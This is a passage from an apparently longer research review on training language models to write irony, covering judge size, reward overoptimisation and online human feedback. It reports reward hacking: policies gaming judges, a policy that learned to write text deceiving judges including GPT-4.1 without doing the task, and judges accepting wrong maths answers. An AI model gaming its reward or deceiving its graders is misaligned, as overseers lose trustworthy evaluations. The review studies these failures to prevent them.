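Larger judges have usually given policies a better reward, though policies can still exploit it. A larger model may recognise irony more often, agree more often with people about which of two texts is better (static accuracy), and withstand more training before the policy learns to exploit its score. Recognition has clearly improved, since GPT-4 beat people on irony stories that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 handled badly. Researchers have studied static accuracy and resistance to exploitation with chat answers, short stories and maths problems, but not with irony.

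### What size does for accuracy

An early formula suggests that size adds only a little to static accuracy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted it to reward models that had learned which of two answers is more helpful:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \ln\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \ln\frac{D}{8 \times 10^{4}}.$$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the size of the dataset. If the logarithms are natural, ten times as many parameters add about 1.6 percentage points, and ten times as much data adds about 3.5. The pattern didn't hold on a second dataset, about summaries, where accuracy changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

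Stories are closer to humour than helpful answers are. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of short stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and counted the story with more upvotes as better. They read 50 pairs closely and noticed that the winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay.

Upvotes partly measure how many people saw a story, so they filtered the pairs. Every story needed at least 10 upvotes, the two totals had to differ by at least 25%, and the winner had to be the newer story, so that it couldn't win just by having more time to collect votes. They also balanced the lengths, because the winner was the longer story in 65% of pairs. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. Filtering mattered more than the number of pairs. A model with a billion parameters levelled off at 65% and 70% when trained on two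 less strictly filtered sets with 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model (Llama, 8B) | 78% |
| Generative reward model, verdict only (Qwen, 7B) | 78% |
| Generative reward model, reasoning first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58% |

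The gap between GPT-4.1 and its smaller version suggests that size helped the prompted judges. Among generative reward models that gave only a verdict, those with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Generative models that reasoned first did poorly at small sizes but improved steadily with size. Results for small scalar models varied a lot by model family. So a small model trained on the voters' choices can beat a far larger one that wasn't, at least among models from early 2025. Newer prompted judges may have closed the gap.

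The kind of preference seems to matter too. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote. Larger models got steadily better at spotting answers with deliberate flaws. On questions with a right answer, often only the larger models improved. Results on tests of subjective preference showed no trend with size.

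Their explanation is partly that the models became more neutral about matters of style, such as length, as they grew, while the raters behind some of the subjective tests were not neutral. This would be a problem for an irony reward, because style is a large part of what people judge in irony. However, the experiment used votes from sites where people mostly want correct answers, so a larger model might still gain from training on votes about jokes. *Beyond Correctness* also found no benefit from size among its scalar reward models, but that result rested on a single large model with doubtful scores.

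Fein and colleagues then tested their scalar model on AI-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and crowd workers compared the stories that the model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. They chose the high-scoring story 57% of the time and the low-scoring one 41% of the time. These comparisons should have been easier than the benchmark's, because each one paired the two extremes of a large batch. The crowd workers may have had different tastes from Reddit's voters, or the model may have been worse at judging AI-written stories. The second possibility would be a more serious problem for a reward, which has to score the policy's own writing.

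### How far a policy can push a score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how long a reward model's score stays useful as a policy is optimised to increase it. Having people rate the outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This reference model labelled pairs of answers to general instructions. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked how the reference model scored the results.

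They optimised in two ways: reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ selection, with $n$ answers to choose from. To measure how far either method had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every output the same probability and grows as they come apart. For best-of-$n$ it has a simple formula:

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the change in the reference score, $R$, followed these two curves:

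$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. With a higher $\alpha$, the reference score rises faster at first, and with a higher $\beta$, further optimisation reduces the gain sooner. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, though its formula doesn't hold very close to $d = 0$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

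Suppose a policy writes $n$ ironic remarks about the cancelled flight and each of two reward models picks one. In this invented example, $\alpha$ is 0.8 for both models, and $\beta$ is 0.2 for the smaller and 0.1 for the larger. The gains are in standard deviations of the reference score.

| Remarks to choose from ($n$) | Distance ($d$) | Gain, smaller reward model | Gain, larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
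| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 | 1.53 |

With four remarks to choose from, the two reward models perform almost equally well, so a developer who tested them that way would see little reason to pay for the larger one. The smaller model performs best with about 147 remarks and has lost a third of its gain by 60,000. The larger model is still improving at 60,000, but it also starts to get worse at around 24 million.

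In the real experiments, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward models grew. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted every size. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta$ to mistakes on text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, so larger models apparently made fewer or less harmful mistakes of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a small change in $\beta$ can move the peak a long way because $\beta$ appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak's distance. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 5.3.

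The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. A KL penalty acted like stopping the training early and didn't improve the reference score at any given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Humor Arena has only slightly more, at 2,543, but Tikhonov and Ivanov's model, which learned weights for only 17 features, predicted the choices of Humor Arena's visitors 77% of the time. The threshold probably depends on how much a model has to learn from the comparisons.

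More data also allows more optimisation, though the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified setting the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Beyond the point where $K$ reaches about $\ln M$, the comparisons contain too little information to support any further gain. Going from 2,500 comparisons to 250,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about a quarter. They then used a reference evaluator with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gain followed the predicted curve closely from 600 comparisons to 300,000. They tested this by selecting and reweighting stored answers, without training a policy.

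*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises later work in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. Those experiments used methods such as direct preference optimisation, where one network serves as both policy and reward model, so they can't separate the effect of a larger reward model from that of a larger policy.

### Judges that train story writers

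In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the two sizes separately for creative writing, using stories from LitBench. Their work is about as close to humour as studies of scale have come.

The reference evaluator was Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of stories with Reddit votes. It relabelled about 21,800 pairs, and judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were trained on those labels. The *answer-only* judges give a verdict immediately and were trained to imitate the reference evaluator's verdicts. The *reasoning* judges write out their thinking first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict.

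The judges then trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for a prompt and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts agreed, direct preference optimisation made the policy more likely to write the winning story and less likely to write the losing one. If they didn't, the pair was dropped. Training lasted about 460 steps, and every ten steps the policy wrote stories for the reference evaluator to compare.

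Raychev and colleagues turned those comparisons into Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on the scale used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time.

Training with larger judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average of its five best ratings was 1467 with an answer-only judge of the same size, 1513 with one of 8 billion parameters and 1630 with one of 14 billion. Reasoning judges also generally improved with size, though the 8-billion one did slightly better than the 14-billion one. In a curve fitted to all the results, doubling the size of an answer-only judge added 136 points. Each configuration ran only once, and the curve has six coefficients for 16 runs, so that figure is a rough description of these experiments and shouldn't be used to predict others.

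The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size on the fixed set of story pairs, but they were usually worse as rewards. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with an answer-only judge reached a higher peak.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead at the peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
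| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, but only five of the intervals exclude zero. The intervals also don't account for variation between repeated training runs.

In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a rating of 803 from the reference evaluator at step 320, then fell to 501 by step 460, while its rating from its own judge, a reasoning model of the same size, rose from 1808 to 1972. Each set of ratings has its own scale, so 803 can't be compared with 1808 or with the ratings from the larger comparison above. The fall means that, according to the reference evaluator, the policy's stories from step 320 would beat its final ones about 85% of the time. The size of the fall depends on where the run stopped,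 since the rating was still 577 at step 450.

Larger policies seemed to reach this point sooner. With the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Gao and colleagues had found almost no effect of policy size, but they measured the peak by distance rather than training steps, and they used older models and a different training method. A larger policy may cover the same distance in fewer steps.

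A policy could also get a high rating with repetitive writing. When the 4-billion-parameter policy with an answer-only judge of the same size was at its peak rating, 94% of its stories had the same opening line. The reference evaluator compared stories one pair at a time, so it could not penalise repetition across stories.

### How far to trust the reference evaluator

All of these ratings come from the reference evaluator, a fine-tuned Qwen model that agreed with Reddit's votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. Nobody knows how often it agrees with readers about stories from a policy that has trained for hundreds of steps. When it rated the policy's later stories lower, they may have become worse for human readers too, or they may only have moved away from what the evaluator scores highly.

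The reasoning and answer-only judges differed in training method as well as format, so comparing them can't show that reasoning itself does harm. Another problem is that the reference evaluator was also an answer-only Qwen3 model, and it may share mistakes with the answer-only judges that it doesn't share with the reasoning ones.

Raychev and colleagues also had a second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compare the peak stories from the two kinds of training on 80 prompts. It chose the answer-only story on 42 of them (52.5%, with an interval from about 42% to 63%). This doesn't settle which kind of training is better, but it casts doubt on the size of the answer-only lead. The reference evaluator's ratings imply that the answer-only side should win about 68% of the time with 4-billion-parameter judges and 82% with 14-billion ones, whereas the second judge chose it 42.5% and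 62.5% of the time. Picking each policy's peak by the reference evaluator's own ratings may have exaggerated the gap.

In mathematics, researchers can check a reward against correct answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school maths problems. The rewards came from judges that were given each solution but not the right answer. These are the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters.

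| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 27% | 89% |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the larger judges were much more reliable. The last two judges are about as large as the best Qwen one but did far worse, so parameter count alone doesn't predict how reliable a judge will be. Being much larger than the policy didn't guarantee reliability either.

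Wang detected no improvement in the policies' mathematics, even with the largest Qwen judge. The small policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% when trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, and ended where it had started with the 7-billion-parameter one. One solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge wrongly accepted was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. A maths judge can redo the sum to catch such an error, but a judge of irony has no comparable check.

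### Accurate judges can be poor rewards

In several of these experiments, a judge's static accuracy did not predict how useful it was in training. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at different points in its own training. Its accuracy was 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version was the better reward.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models didn't necessarily produce better language models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) groups eight reward models together as strong, with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. The lowest-scoring of them produced the best policy after reinforcement learning. The eight policies were within 1.2 points of one another, so their order could be chance, but the 13-point range in benchmark scores made no visible difference to the results.

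Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes affect training more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings are harmless to the policy being trained, and that some even help. In the airport example, suppose a reward model wrongly scores "This is so annoying" above "Oh great, great, great, a cancelled flight". If the policy no longer writes either remark, the mistake does no harm. But if the reward model overrates a strange remark that the policy has just begun to produce, that mistake could ruin the training run. Measures of accuracy that weight mistakes by their harm usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

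*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration. The reference evaluator, a large reasoning model called gpt-oss-120b, supplied the labels for judges built on smaller Qwen3 models. In this table, an agreement of 0 means chance level, and 100 means a judge's scores match the reference evaluator's exactly.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Policy's score from the reference |
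|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference | 89.3 | rose |
| 14B, answer-only | 87.8 | fell |
| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference | 85.9 | rose |
| 4B, reasoning from reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | stayed low |

Agreement doesn't predict the outcome. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point in agreement, but only one produced policies that the reference evaluator scored highly. Among answer-only judges, larger ones delayed reward hacking and allowed a higher peak, much as in Gao and colleagues' results, but none prevented it, even with 14 billion parameters.

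The two successes were not real. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the highest-scoring policies and found that it had learned to write text that deceives judges, without doing what users had asked. It also deceived GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training and preferred this policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark. The policy had 8 billion parameters and was trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge, yet it fooled far larger models. A larger reference evaluator is therefore not a sufficient safeguard, and somebody has to read the outputs.

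### Does written reasoning help?

The studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning improves even static accuracy. It lowered accuracy from 78% to 72% in LitBench, while Raychev and colleagues found that it raised accuracy at every model size. Training probably explains much of the difference. LitBench's reasoning judges imitated explanations by GPT-4.1. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on a larger model's explanations, it reached only 64.7%, compared with 83.2% after reinforcement learning. The labels also differed. LitBench's came from votes, while Raychev and colleagues used labels from a model, whose verdicts may be more consistent and so easier to predict.

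When judges were used as rewards, Raychev and colleagues got better results from judges that didn't reason, while Liu and colleagues got better results from judges that did. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning did poorly in both studies. Liu and colleagues' better judges had first learned to copy the reference evaluator's reasoning. Raychev and colleagues couldn't have tried this because their reference evaluator didn't reason. In each study, the better judges reasoned only if the reference evaluator did, so some of their advantage may come from resembling the model that graded the results.

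The quality of a reward model's reasoning may matter more than its presence. *R-Align* (2026) scored reward models on how often their verdicts were right, and also on a stricter measure that considers whether their reasons were sound. Verdict accuracy only weakly predicted how good the trained policy would be. The stricter score predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark. A judge that preferred the traveller's remark only because it opens with "Wonderful" would count as accurate but teach the policy the wrong lesson.

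The evidence for using a larger judge is currently stronger than the evidence for using one that reasons. Larger judges did better in experiments by several groups, using different models and tasks, including one task with known correct answers. The benefit of reasoning has depended on how the judge learned to reason and which model did the grading.

### Nobody has drawn these curves for irony

None of these studies scored irony, separated the funny stories in LitBench from the rest, or had people judge a policy's writing throughout training. Each reference evaluator was a single model with one set of preferences, so the curves can't show what happens when half an audience loves a remark and the other half hates it. The experiments that compared judges of several sizes and tracked the policy stopped at 14 billion parameters, well short of today's leading models.

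The closest this work comes to a joke is a riddle that Gao and colleagues give as an example: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a very small reward model chose among 10 answers, it picked the correct one, "A sponge", which the reference evaluator scored at 0.48. From 1,000 answers, it picked a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer that calls a pothole a structural vulnerability, which scored 0.55, so the reference evaluator rated a wrong answer above the correct one. One example is weak evidence, and a modern evaluator would surely get this riddle right.

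## Can a small amount of human feedback keep the reward on target?

Updating a reward model with judgments of the policy's newest outputs seems to keep it useful for longer. But the best recent results took thousands of expert judgments, with a language model acting as the expert. The evidence comes from work on summaries, stories, research plans and cartoon captions, not irony.

### Judging what the policy writes now

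A policy in training keeps producing text unlike the reward model's training data. One remedy is *online* feedback, which means collecting new data as the policy changes. Developers train the policy for a while, have people judge a few of its current outputs, update the reward model and continue. With *offline* feedback, people make all the judgments before the policy's training, and the reward model then stays fixed. The caption-contest votes that Zhou and colleagues used are offline feedback.

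Suppose a policy has learned to put "Wonderful" in front of every misfortune: "Wonderful. My suitcase is in Lisbon." "Wonderful. The lift is broken." People who read a sample would soon tire of this, and training the reward model on their choices could make it score other remarks higher. These readers only have to notice that the remarks have become bad, whereas Larson had to think of each laughter cue before deleting it.

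It matters which remarks they compare, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Say the reward model adds $w$ for opening with "Wonderful", and scores the rest of two remarks at $a$ and $b$. If both open that way, the difference is

$$(w + a) - (w + b) = a - b,$$

so their choice contains no information about $w$. To correct it, the new data must include pairs in which only one remark uses the trick, such as a current output against an older one.

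### An early test with summaries and style

Christiano and colleagues had already seen Pong agents go wrong when all the comparisons came at the start of training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the timing of feedback also mattered for GPT-2. In two tasks, the model continued book excerpts in a happy or vividly descriptive style. In two others, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles. Labellers picked the best of four outputs. In the online version, the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times as new labels arrived.

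Labellers preferred the online policy's summaries of Reddit posts to the offline policy's 71% of the time according to the paper's main text, but 64% according to its results table. The table gives 65% for news articles. Any of these figures would be a clear preference, but training runs varied a lot. On the Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, and more labels should not have made it worse. Some of the online policy's lead could therefore come from chance differences between training runs.

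Online feedback made almost no difference to style. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline policies split the happiness comparisons evenly, and the online policy won 52% of the vividness comparisons.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needed very little data because a pretrained model can learn to recognise positive text from a few labelled examples. Their results fit this, since 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000. The style policies may also have changed less during training, because the continuations were only 24 tokens long and a KL penalty kept the policy close to the original model. The summarising policy changed much more. It opened 78% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, compared with 10% for the original model. A reward model trained only on the original model's summaries would have had far fewer examples that open this way.

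Irony probably falls between the two. Recognising it resembles recognising happiness, which pretrained models do well. But ranking two ironic remarks is harder, and a policy may find ways to score well that the original model rarely used.

Fresh labels didn't fix another problem with the summaries. Labellers preferred the online policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, although the policy mostly copied whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers mainly checked for copying, because the check is quick and copied summaries are usually accurate. If so, the reward model learned to favour copying because the labellers did, and more labels from the same people would only have reinforced this.

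Collecting labels continuously made careless labelling harder to catch, because a labeller's choices could enter training before anyone had assessed their work. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead, with the reward model fixed between batches. They also proposed asking people to describe what is wrong with an output. Two people may disagree about a summary's worst fault but can still agree that the faults they each found are real.

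### Turning written comments into a reward

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) presents a training method built around such comments. The method is for "fuzzy" tasks, such as diplomacy or moral philosophy, which nobody can check easily and objectively. The paper considers cases where experts can still recognise good work but can't read everything the model being trained writes.

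Experts can use written comments to point out a fault that every remark in the sample shares, which they can't do by only comparing the remarks. For example, an expert might write that "Wonderful" has become a habit and that the rest of the remark would suit any misfortune.

In the first of two tasks, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories on a given topic. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the best first experiment in an AI safety project. Larger Claude models stood in for the human experts, critiquing each output and then scoring it out of 100. The proxy reward came from a grader that started from the same model as the policy, so the two were about equally capable. The setup imitates a situation in which the expert knows more than the grader but is too expensive to use all the time.

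Ye and Benton used the critiques to improve the grader in two ways. The first changed only the grader's instructions. A strong model read ten outputs with the expert's critiques and the grader's assessments, identified where the two differed, and wrote a rubric to bring the grader closer to the expert. The researchers generated 10 or 20 rubrics this way, kept the three that agreed best with the expert, and averaged their scores. The policy then trained for 50 steps at a time, and after each block the expert scored 100 outputs. If the expert's scores had dropped significantly, training stopped and the process began again with new critiques. They checked often because overoptimisation was hard to reverse.

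The second way was to fine-tune the grader to write the expert's critiques and scores itself. After every few hundred steps of policy training, the expert assessed new outputs, and the grader was also trained on those assessments.

To measure success, Ye and Benton also trained policies directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgments. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They report the other methods as a share of that gain:

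$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{R_{\text{method}} - R_{\text{start}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{start}}}.$$

| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics rewritten from critiques | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques, less data | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
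| Fine-tuned on critiques, more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics helped with the stories, but almost all the improvement had come by the end of the first update. For research plans, they did no better than the original instructions, perhaps because Haiku was already a decent grader. Fine-tuning worked much better on both tasks. This suggests that a page of advice can't convey everything in a few thousand critiques, at least to a small grader.

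The critiques seem to have mattered more than the scores. A grader trained on the expert's critiques without the scores recovered about 80% of the gain for stories, the same as one trained on both. Another grader was trained only on the scores, with a scalar output layer and as much data as the best grader, and the policy began to overoptimise against it within 200 steps of every update. That result doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques, though, because the scalar grader also could not write out an assessment before scoring.

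The best evidence for fresh feedback comes from a further test on the stories. Ye and Benton took graders from different stages of the process and used each to train a new policy from scratch. The policy trained with the first grader, which had been trained only on the original model's stories, didn't recover the full gain. The policies trained with the second and third graders, which had also been trained on stories from partly trained policies, did recover it. All three graders agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, but the later two agreed better on stories written after several hundred steps of training. The later graders had also been trained on more critiques in total, so fresh feedback may not explain all of the difference.

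### How they checked the policies

Expert checks cost money, so Ye and Benton looked for a cheaper way to tell whether a grader would lead the policy astray. If $A_{\text{proxy}}$ is how far the grader rates an output above the average for its prompt, a small training step should change the expert's average score by roughly

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{proxy}}],$$

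where $\eta$ is the step size. A grader that tends to favour the outputs the expert favours should therefore improve the policy.

A small amount of human feedback sometimes failed to keep the reward on target. A related estimate mostly predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest this happens because faults such as incoherence or excessive length can make quality collapse suddenly. Agreement still helped in choosing between similar graders, but it couldn't replace direct checks on the policy.

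The expert is the larger uncertainty, because the same Claude model wrote the critiques and graded the final stories, and nobody reports that people preferred those stories. It was also prompted to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings, so some of its preferences came from the prompt. Liu and colleagues' policies had satisfied their reference evaluator by learning to deceive it, and a high score from the Claude expert can't rule out the same thing here. Ye and Benton list the use of a model in place of a human expert as a limitation, along with running each method only once or twice.

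Even policies trained directly on the expert's scores eventually collapsed into repetitive writing, and the researchers had to decide by hand where to stop the runs.

### How small is a small amount?

The rubric method used about 3,000 expert judgments for stories, 50 times fewer than direct training, so direct training must have used about 150,000. Cutting that 20-fold would leave about 7,500. If a person needed 15 minutes to read a story and write a critique, 7,500 critiques would take 1,875 hours, or about a year of full-time work. A critique of a one-line ironic remark might take a minute, for a total of 125 hours. Supervising irony would therefore take relatively little human time, but if members of the audience disagreed with each other, several people would have to judge each remark.

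The rubric method based each rubric on only ten critiques, but choosing between rubrics took 800 judgments for stories and 960 for research plans. Having the expert criticise outputs on which the grader was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert worked no better than having the expert criticise a random sample.

Updating a reward model takes computation as well as human labour. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes retraining the model at every iteration as too computationally demanding, and instead gives it access to the policy's changing hidden states. That could help the reward model track what the policy is doing, but it adds no new human opinion on whether the result is good.

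### Rewards that imitate expert reasoning

Another way to manage with less expert feedback is to get more out of it before training starts. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this for stories in *Rewarding Creativity*. Professional screenwriters had compared more than 4,000 pairs of stories without giving reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote an analysis of each pair, covering qualities such as plot, character and originality, and ended with a verdict. The researchers kept about 1,400 analyses whose verdict matched the screenwriters' and stayed the same when the stories swapped places.

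The researchers trained a generative reward model to imitate these analyses. They then trained it on the remaining pairs, and on others where several language models agreed, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They gave extra weight to confident mistakes and to correct verdicts made with low confidence, and less weight to confident correct ones.

The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 54.1% for a scalar reward model of the same size, 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scalar model did little better than guessing, so beating it isn't impressive. Fein and colleagues' scalar model did much better on Reddit's votes about stories, though those pairs may have been easier.

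The more important result comes from human judgments of the policy's stories. On 300 new prompts, annotators preferred the trained policy to its earlier version 72.4% of the time and to Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.1% of the time, with ties making up some of the rest. They also preferred it 62.7% of the time to a policy trained the same way with the scalar reward. This is better evidence than most humour experiments offer, because they usually use a model as the judge.

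However, the reward model stayed frozen while the policy trained, so the result is not evidence for online feedback. The policy also kept training on excerpts from published novels, which may have stopped it from drifting into strange text. For irony, the equivalent would be mixing in ironic remarks by good writers.

Vural and colleagues used expert-like reasoning to train a judge of cartoon captions, not a writer. Their reward for each answer was

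$$R = 0.4R_{\text{choice}} + 0.2R_{\text{format}} + \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\,(0.2R_{\text{visual}} + 0.2R_{\text{style}}).$$

The last two parts count only for correct choices, so a correct answer in the required format scores at least 0.6 and a wrong one at most 0.2. For the visual part, a small language model checks the reasoning for up to ten details of the cartoon, including what is incongruous about it. For style, it looks for everyday phrasing, effective punctuation, wordplay, metaphor and a punchline at the end.

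With a 7-billion-parameter model, the two extra rewards raised accuracy on pairs of one finalist and one non-finalist from 58.0% to 64.4%. With more equal weights, accuracy reached only 59.7%. The researchers chose the final weights on the same 385 pairs they used to report the result, and the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the true benefit may be much smaller.

The "expert" reasoning also had limited input from experts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the worked analyses from a template based on professional practice, sometimes after being told which caption to defend. GPT-4o reworded them, and three researchers with computer science backgrounds checked and corrected some of them. Language models then rated the quality of the trained model's reasoning.

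The paper's samples suggest that the model learned to name the elements of humour more readily than to find them in a cartoon. When asked to caption a fairy holding a plunger, it used the phrase "visual irony" five times in its reasoning. Another cartoon shows a wolf trying on a sheepskin in a shop for predators. The model mistook the scene for horned monsters modelling clothes, yet credited its chosen caption with irony, metaphor and a double meaning. The visual and style rewards rose quickly in training and then levelled off, which Vural and colleagues take as a sign of successful alignment. The reward curves would look much the same if the model had learned which words the small judge scored highly.

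### What fresh judgments can miss

All of these methods assume that someone can recognise a good output. But people may disagree about which outputs are good, and an expert's comments can pull a reward away from its intended audience. Vural and colleagues' professional captionist often disagreed with the crowd, so a policy that learned from the captionist's critiques might write better captions by professional standards but amuse the voters less.

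Labellers' standards can also shift as the policy changes. When Ziegler and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 10 in an earlier version of their experiment, the ratings drifted during training as labellers got used to the new outputs. If every remark in the queue is now "Wonderful" plus a misfortune, labellers may start giving the best of them an 8. Comparing new outputs with older ones would make this drift easier to detect.

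Labellers can sometimes see that training has gone wrong but have no way to stop it. In one run by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug reversed the reward but left the text fluent. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run.

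A policy also has many chances to find new flaws in the grader before the next update. Ye and Benton's story policy wrote 3,200 stories in each block of 50 steps (64 per step), and when the grader used rubrics, the expert checked 100 outputs after each block. That sample would have had a 37% chance of missing a trick that appeared in 1% of stories. Checking more often would catch the trick sooner but use up the expert time that the method saves.

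Retraining can even make matters worse, as Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue. They treat training as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model then fits itself to whatever the policy wrote. A policy that looked ahead would maximise

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) + \langle \bar g,\ \mathcal{I}(x, y) \rangle.$$

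Here $\mathcal{I}$ is how training on the output would change the reward model's parameters, and $\bar g$ is the direction of change that would raise the policy's average reward. The extra term reduces the policy's incentive to produce overrated outputs, because judging them would lead to a correction. Ordinary training leaves this term out, so the policy exploits the reward model's errors for immediate reward. Those exploits fill the next round of data, and training on them can reinforce the errors. Gauthier and colleagues call this *alignment collapse*.

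In small experiments, collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, which could well be the case for irony. A penalty based on the missing term prevented collapse in simulations and in a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. However, the theory assumes that the reward model has a single best fit to its data. Large neural networks generally don't, so the penalty may work less well on the models developers would use.

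## Does success with irony show that human values can be specified the same way?

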